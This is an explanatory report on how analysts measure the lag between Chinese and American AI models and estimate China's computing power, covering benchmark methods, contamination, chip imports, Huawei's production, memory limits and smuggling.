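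Scenario writers can also choose scenarios that favour the policy they want. In Anthropic's first scenario, the measures it supports bring a longer lead, stronger alliances, better cybersecurity, faster growth and more leverage over Beijing. In its second, nearly everything goes badly. Neither includes a drawback of the recommended measures, such as lost chip sales, Chinese retaliation or more difficulty reaching a safety agreement. Ding calls this pairing a false choice and says that many people who could criticise it well now work for Anthropic or hope to. The British scenarios leave policy out, which avoids the problem.

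Even carefully built scenarios depend on the writer's judgement. The Centre for Future Generations discarded every combination in which the US and China start an all-out AI race before AI can automate research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority until then. But the US imposed its chip controls on national security grounds in October 2022, before AI could automate research. The discarded combinations are among the most relevant to whether controls make sense if AI progress is slow.

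### The case for scenarios

Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario can be useful without being probable. The European team decided against assigning likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to think through each future and the decisions that could lead there. The team first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but outside experts persuaded it to add an ending in which a tense rivalry lasts for years.

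Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that they notice questions they had overlooked when they write out a whole story. Unlike a general statement that China is "catching up," a whole story also commits them to details that others can check later, such as China's share of the world's compute in mid-2026.

Scenarios are also useful for examining decisions that the larger stories skip. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese model, GLM 6, as capable as Mythos Preview, and describes several ways its developer might handle it. In one, the company publishes the weights within hours, so anyone in the world could download the model. A six-month lag would then mean something quite different from the same lag with a model that Beijing keeps to itself. China's draft export controls of October 2026, which would cover some of the largest models, make the choice of whether to publish a practical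 one.

This defence fits the European and British scenarios better than Anthropic's. Those scenarios are meant to widen officials' views, so they can leave the odds open. Anthropic is asking Congress for particular laws, which implies a claim about what those laws would achieve. It has not published the two estimates that would express this claim, namely the chance of a lead of at least 12 months in 2028 if Congress and the administration adopt the measures, and the chance if they do not.

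## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is the gap measured?

To estimate how far policy could extend the American lead, analysts need a figure for the lead today. Their figures for 2026 range from about six weeks to about nine months, mostly because the analysts measure different things with different tests.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the best American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese developers will need to reach the level of today's best American model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that most published figures measure the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI helps researchers.

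Suppose American models gain one point a month on some test, and their best score rises from 100 in January 2025 to 112 in January 2026. That month, a Chinese company releases a model that scores 106. American models reached 106 in July 2025, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is the time the Chinese company will need to reach 112, which is six months if it also gains one point a month, or a year if it gains half a point.

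If an American company releases a model the next day that scores 120, the backward-looking lag is still six months, because American models reached 106 in July 2025. But at one point a month, the Chinese company now needs 14 months to reach the new top score.

Real scores rise less smoothly than this because companies release models weeks or months apart. A Chinese model rarely gets the same score as an earlier American one, so an analyst can measure the lag from the last American record-holder that scored lower, which gives a longer lag, or from the first one that scored higher, which gives a shorter lag. scaling01 reports the two lags as a range and also fits a trend line through each country's best models. Trend lines are less sensitive to the timing of single releases, but they hide sudden jumps.

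### How item response theory works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. The raw score depends on how hard the tasks are, so 90 percent on one benchmark may take less ability than 40 percent on another. Item response theory, which comes from research on school and psychological tests, gets around this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a simple version to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in April 2026. The method has three steps:

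1. Each model has an unknown capability, θ, and each task has an unknown difficulty, δ.
2. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. If its capability is two units higher, it succeeds 88 percent of the time, and if two units lower, 12 percent.
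3. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the actual record of successes and failures. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five fields, which were cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3 to 1. Under CAISI's formula, the odds equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI sets the scale so that every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success.

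On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times (3^2.3) DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is probably between about 10 and 16.

When one model has twelve times another's odds of solving a task, the difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99.9 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4 should still succeed about 99 percent of the time. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a large gap in scores on one test and none on another. Both models scored 96 percent on problems from a 2024 university-run mathematics contest,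 but on a set of hard cybersecurity puzzles GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek V4 an estimated 32 percent.

The formula also describes a model's ability with a single number, which is only an approximation. DeepSeek V4 did slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but its overall score was 199 points lower.

### What the main measures give

CAISI measures the gap in months by finding the American model whose performance is closest to the Chinese model's and comparing their release dates. DeepSeek V4 performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to pick tests that suited its model. CAISI may have an interest too, since it belongs to the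 Commerce Department, as BIS does. But it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI also uses item response theory, but it gives each benchmark a second number for how sharply its scores separate stronger models from weaker ones. On this index, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The average uses data up to about December 2025.

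In Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026, which cover the later Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks just below GPT-5. This agrees with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two organisations use similar mathematics and some of the same benchmarks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are not released, but only on cyber skills. The strongest open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only the seven-month-old Opus 4.5 in simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January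 to September 2025.

AISI treats the simulated-network result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI also did not tune the models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated what the open models can do.

The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of benchmark scores, and the company's staff choose the weights. The index emphasises practical work such as coding and office tasks. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated that tests of AI agents and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the index. He argued that it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability, partly because it does not account for how difficult each benchmark is.

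Artificial Analysis also changes the index every few months, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. The engineer Sebastian Raschka avoids this by using the company's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. For each open-weight model, he finds the first closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days from its release to the release of the open model's weights. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most of these lags are between two and six months. Raschka's method gives the shorter end of any range because it counts from a closed model that is at least as good as the open one.

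Arena rankings come from votes by users, who compare two unnamed models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far ahead of every other model in WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, according to scaling01. The votes measure which pages people like, and a model can win them without being able to do the hardest tasks, so first place there is weak evidence of how far Chinese models lag in general ability.

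Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of about 3 percent. Such percentages tend to shrink as both countries' models approach full marks on a test, even if the difference in capability stays the same.

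### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for one week and Claude Fable 5 for five weeks, so these results suggested that China had nearly caught up.

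However, Moonshot chose benchmarks that favoured its model's strengths. scaling01 counted 24 of the 35 as tests of vision or work as an agent, and none as tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

scaling01 then measured the backward-looking lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, about 1.5 months behind. On the ECI he had to calculate a provisional score from the results available in the first days, and it put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines gave longer lags on both, of 2.9 and 6.1 months. Epoch's own score, which came later, was almost two points higher than his but fell in the same place, between GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March.

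Even the ECI figure is imprecise. Epoch gives Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The American frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the uncertainty in this score alone means the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

The forward-looking lag was longer. scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026. He put its ECI at about 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index, then extended the trend of Chinese models to that level. The combined Chinese trend reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's and Zhipu's individual trends both reach it at the end of December 2026, a little under nine months after Mythos Preview. These dates are about five to eight months after Kimi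 K3's announcement in July.

These dates depend heavily on the index. Scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never cross on the ECI, but on the Artificial Analysis index they show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. An analyst could use the same model releases to predict either a lasting American lead or a Chinese one.

Chinese developers reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview sooner in at least one narrow skill. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, a benchmark of flaws in Google Chrome's code. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it argues that publishing the weights of such models is risky. One benchmark also cannot establish when a Chinese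 model will match Mythos Preview overall.

CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyber tasks and found it well behind the leading American models, The Decoder reports. CAISI based its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so the score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

The table compares the lags of four Chinese models from 2026. On the ECI, the shorter lag is measured from the first American model that scored higher than the Chinese model, and the longer lag from the last American record-holder that scored lower.

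| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI score | Lag on the ECI | Other estimates of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 months | CAISI: about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 months | CAISI: about 6 months overall and 4 in cyber; AISI: 4–7 months in cyber |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01: 1.2–1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index; Raschka: 95 days |
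| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9–5.8 months | None |

The lag on the ECI fell by about four months between April and July. Part of that drop reflects when each company released its models, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was already behind another Chinese model on the index when it came out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher, at 151.0.

### Why the answers differ

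Results are misleading if the test's answers were in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs the memorised code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so contamination inflates scores in general and does not necessarily favour Chinese models.

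Private tests, whose questions or answers developers cannot see, reduce the problem. Chinese models tend to do worse on them. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, CAISI measured 74 percent for DeepSeek V4 and 81 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a coding benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private, the two models scored 44 and 78 percent.

Artificial Analysis found a similar but larger change when it launched version 5 of its index on 27 October 2026. Private tests and tests with hidden answers make up 60 percent of the new version's weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model was 3 points under the old version and 12 under the new one, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46. The gap was widest on scientific research tasks and on hard academic questions, where Opus 5.5 scored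 68 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's coding tests.

Contamination may explain part of this change, but Artificial Analysis also dropped three benchmarks and added harder ones, and hard tests separate models that score about the same on easier ones. Chinese companies may also have practised more on the kinds of task found in popular public benchmarks. Old tests need replacing in any case. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to the period in which it was designed.

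American companies also have models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any outside partner. Epoch dates models by their public release, so its figures miss this part of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the measured lag at six to seven months and adds about two for unreleased American models, on the grounds that Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the author's personal estimate. Internal models matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, because a company can use them for research before it sells them, but they matter less for comparing what armies and businesses can buy.

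Reports often confuse the gap between open and closed models with the gap between China and the United States. The two differ because US companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI also publish model weights, while Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the frontier's usual pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months, so four months is probably a low estimate.

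The open-weight gap depends on which models count as open. When Artificial Analysis published version 5, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best model that anyone could download scored 32. The gap was therefore 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as open and 26 points if it did not.

Scores also depend on how much computing a model can use for each task. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04. A comparison at maximum effort therefore partly reflects how much the tester is willing to spend. In May CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. The Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. A buyer who wanted mid-level ability at a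 low price might therefore have seen no American lead. But the lead at the top does not come only from expensive settings, since in October OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27 a task, 9 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The gap in November and December 2026

The score gap between the best American and best Chinese models grew again in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Late that month, Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the leading Chinese model, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap was 18 points, up from 12 a month earlier.

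Zhipu began offering GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November. TechNode reported that the model can interpret images and has stronger coding abilities (*Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). Its release did not change the top Chinese place on the index in the first days, and outside testers can do less with subscription access than with published weights.

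Raschka's tracker shows a shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for Kimi K3. On the day Moonshot published its weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old, so by this measure the lag had shrunk by a month. Yet on 3 December the Progress Index had Fable 5.2 at 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337. The two results are compatible because a stronger American model widens the gap in scores at once but does not change when American models first reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The backward-looking lag at its release therefore stays at 64 days.

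Other methods give longer estimates. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI measured only cyber skills and found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind in general. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that the lag could grow to nine months. Nobody has measured a gap that long, and the figure is a projection of what the new limits on rented chips and distillation might do.

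The evidence best fits a backward-looking lag of about five to seven months in general ability among publicly available models. Epoch's average, its scores for Kimi K3 and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 all fall in or near this range. The estimates of two months or less come from an index that its makers have since rebuilt around private tests, or from a method that always takes the shorter figure. Including unreleased American models would add perhaps two months, making the lag seven to nine months.

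How much Chinese progress must slow for a forecast to come true depends on the size of the American lead today. If the lead is six months, it will reach 12 months in two years only if Chinese progress slows to 75 percent of the American pace. If the lead is two months, Chinese progress would have to slow to 58 percent. If it is nine months, slowing to 88 percent would be enough, so the controls could have a much smaller effect and still produce a 12-month lead.

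## How do analysts estimate China's computing power?

How far policy can slow Chinese developers depends largely on how much compute they have, but nobody publishes that figure. Smugglers hide their sales, and cloud companies keep their customer lists private. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that none of the four major American cloud providers would say what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies. Analysts therefore estimate each source of chips separately and add up the results.

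### One unit for many chips

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. The usual method divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H200 counts as 1 and the newer B200 as about 2.5. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, counts as roughly 0.77, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 as 0.5.

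The estimated gap between the US and China depends on whether analysts count chips or measure their computing power. Harithas's count for CSIS gives the US about three times as many chips as China. But ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.5 million of China's chips are weakened H20s, each equivalent to only 0.15 of an H100.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, but ignore how fast a chip can read its memory, which often matters more when a model answers users. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at answering users. The unit is also based on the manufacturer's specifications rather than measured performance. DeepSeek researchers found that the Ascend 910C performs only about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

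### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk put the compute available to China in early 2026 at about 2.8 million H100e, of which 1.8 million was inside the country.

| Source of compute | Main evidence | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Sales by Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | Company reports and shipment estimates | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
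| Smuggled chips | Indictments, press investigations, simulation | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | Tender documents, reports on data centres, simulation | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the individual ranges are right, the real uncertainty is probably smaller, because all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once.

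Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimates. They include about 198,000 A100s imported before the October 2022 controls, about 237,000 A800s and H800s imported over the following year, and the H20s.

The figure for Chinese designers mixes chips that China made with chips that it obtained abroad. It includes about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, each with one processor die (the piece of silicon that does the computing), and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. McGuire estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million such dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so in principle all these Huawei chips could contain Taiwanese processors. The 904,000 figure is therefore a much better measure of what Chinese companies have bought than of what Chinese factories can produce.

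ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing power from demand, starting with how much compute the country's AI companies need. It found that training and serving Chinese models requires at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumed that the whole stock of chips is busy only 20 percent of the time, since some chips are in reserve, in transit or idle between runs, and again arrived at a total of 2.8 million H100e. The match between the two estimates depends on the 20 percent assumption. At 40 percent, the same method gives 1.4 million, and at 10 percent it gives 5.6 million.

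A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the figure measures speed on 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. If it measures speed on 8-bit numbers, it equals about 0.8 million H100e.

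### From silicon wafers to finished chips

China's future chip production is harder to estimate than its past purchases. A chipmaker prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, then cuts them apart into pieces called dies. Forecasters multiply the number of wafers a factory processes each month by the number of dies that fit on a wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work. They then divide by the number of dies in each finished chip.

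Larger dies reduce the number of working chips per wafer because fewer fit on it and each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In a 2026 study of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. The same factory would get a yield of 12 percent on an 800-square-millimetre AI chip.

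The formula helps to explain why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950 than in its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, even though the new processor is a third slower. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. A standard wafer holds roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 18 percent of the larger dies and 35 percent of the smaller ones would work, so each wafer would yield about 7 Ascend 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Huawei would therefore get more than twice as much compute from each wafer by making the 950. SMIC, which makes the processors, does not publish its yields, so these results are only illustrative.

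McGuire thought the slower chip might mean that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in volume. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei gave up speed to get more working chips. This fits the same facts but would imply a higher total output.

Wafers do not seem to be in short supply. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 25 chips per wafer, a million Ascend 950s would take 40,000 wafers, less than a month of SMIC's 2026 capacity. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could get tens of millions of dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. Much higher forecasts of Huawei's output are usually based on this kind of calculation.

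### Why memory may be the limit

A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese companies can make little of it so far. Before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese buyers stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI worked out how long they would last:

1. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. An Ascend 910B takes four stacks and an Ascend 910C takes eight, and about a fifth of the chips fail during assembly.
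3. By the end of 2025 Huawei had therefore used about 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for about 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs.

Memory smuggled in 2025 raises that to about 430,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026 and estimates that little of Huawei's production that year will depend on Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
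|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower conventional memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Counting only the Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the share would be about half a percent.

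The forecast for Chinese HBM is sensitive to assumptions about timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as the rates at the end of each year and adds five months for turning a wafer into a finished chip. These two assumptions alone cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

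Huawei has partly worked around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by using ordinary memory in half of its 2026 chips. These chips produce answers more slowly but are still useful for reading long inputs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold, because its processors improve faster than Huawei's. The computing power China produces with its own HBM would therefore still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide that year, it would reach about 11 percent. An optimistic projection for 2030 has Huawei producing the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

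### Where the 4 percent and 2 percent come from

Anthropic's *2028* puts Huawei's total computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Decoder notes that Anthropic took the numbers from an outside analysis. They come from McGuire, who opposes looser controls and published them a week after President Trump announced the H200 sales.

McGuire compared the product roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the roadmaps implied a 17-fold gap by the second half of 2027. He multiplied each chip's performance by an assumed number of units. For Nvidia he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 50 percent growth in each of the next two years. For Huawei he used two cases:

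| | Units in 2025 | Units in 2026 | Units in 2027 | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3 percent, falling to 1 percent in 2027 |
| High case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5, then 4, then 2 percent |

Anthropic quoted the 4 and 2 percent figures from the high case, which is the most favorable to Huawei. That was sensible, because production in 2025 turned out larger than most analysts had expected. The US Commerce Department expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, the number McGuire had considered very aggressive. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million units is midway between McGuire's two cases.

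The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a lower estimate in October 2025. It estimated that Huawei's production in 2026 would be between 1 and 2 percent of American production. David Feith, of the conservative Hudson Institute, presented this estimate to a Senate committee in June 2026 in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), while arguing for stronger controls.

All these estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Even the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range puts it at no more than 6 percent of Nvidia in 2026. The estimates differ by a factor of two to four on how much compute Huawei makes, which matters for judging how much imported chips would add. Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia also leaves out other companies. Google's AI chips supplied about 34 percent as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025, by McGuire's estimate, while Cambricon, another Chinese designer, might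 supply 12 percent as much as Huawei.

### The H200s that mostly did not arrive

Estimates of legal imports in 2026 depended on how many H200s would reach China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) calculated the most that could be sold under the January rule, which capped each seller's exports to China at half of what it had shipped to American customers. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide. IFP assumed that about half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the US, which puts Nvidia's limit at roughly 787,000. Adding about 30,000 similar chips from AMD gives 817,000. IFP raised its ceiling to one million in case public data understated American sales.

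IFP wrote that if China received one million H200s, it would get about four times as much compute as it could make itself in 2026. Those chips are worth one million H100 equivalents, which implies domestic production of about 250,000. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 for Huawei alone, and by that estimate the same shipment would roughly double China's new supply.

IFP also examined how the exports would affect supply for American buyers. Each H200 needs six stacks of HBM, and Nvidia's more powerful B200 needs eight of the same stacks. When memory is scarce, making 100,000 H200s for China could therefore delay about 75,000 B200s, and the United States would give up 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. This applies only to newly made chips. IFP found little evidence that selling the 700,000 H200s Nvidia already had in stock would deprive American customers of chips.

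The chips were then held up, mostly on the Chinese side, because Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million by January, but Feith reported that none had arrived as of April. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of their allowances, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

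By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and planned no more shipments, but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

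Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. That figure covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, not just the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, it would buy at most 89,000 H200s, a small fraction of IFP's ceiling. That ceiling was IFP's calculation of what Washington would permit, but many readers could mistake it for a forecast of what China would get.

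China may gain another legal supply of chips in 2027. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a weaker workstation card that the rules allow, and plan to use them mainly to run models. But Nvidia cannot make nearly enough of them. One source told Reuters that customers might get only 5 to 10 percent of their orders, according to dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026).

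### Smuggled chips

Researchers cannot count smuggled chips, so they extrapolate from those that journalists and prosecutors have found. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the work and put the total up to the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI used two methods:

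- Diversion: Epoch AI listed known allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. It discounted them for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up by assuming that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. This gave about 530,000.
- Resale: Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, somewhere between about 200 and 12,000. It added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000.

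The first method depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI had to borrow from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the listed allegations.

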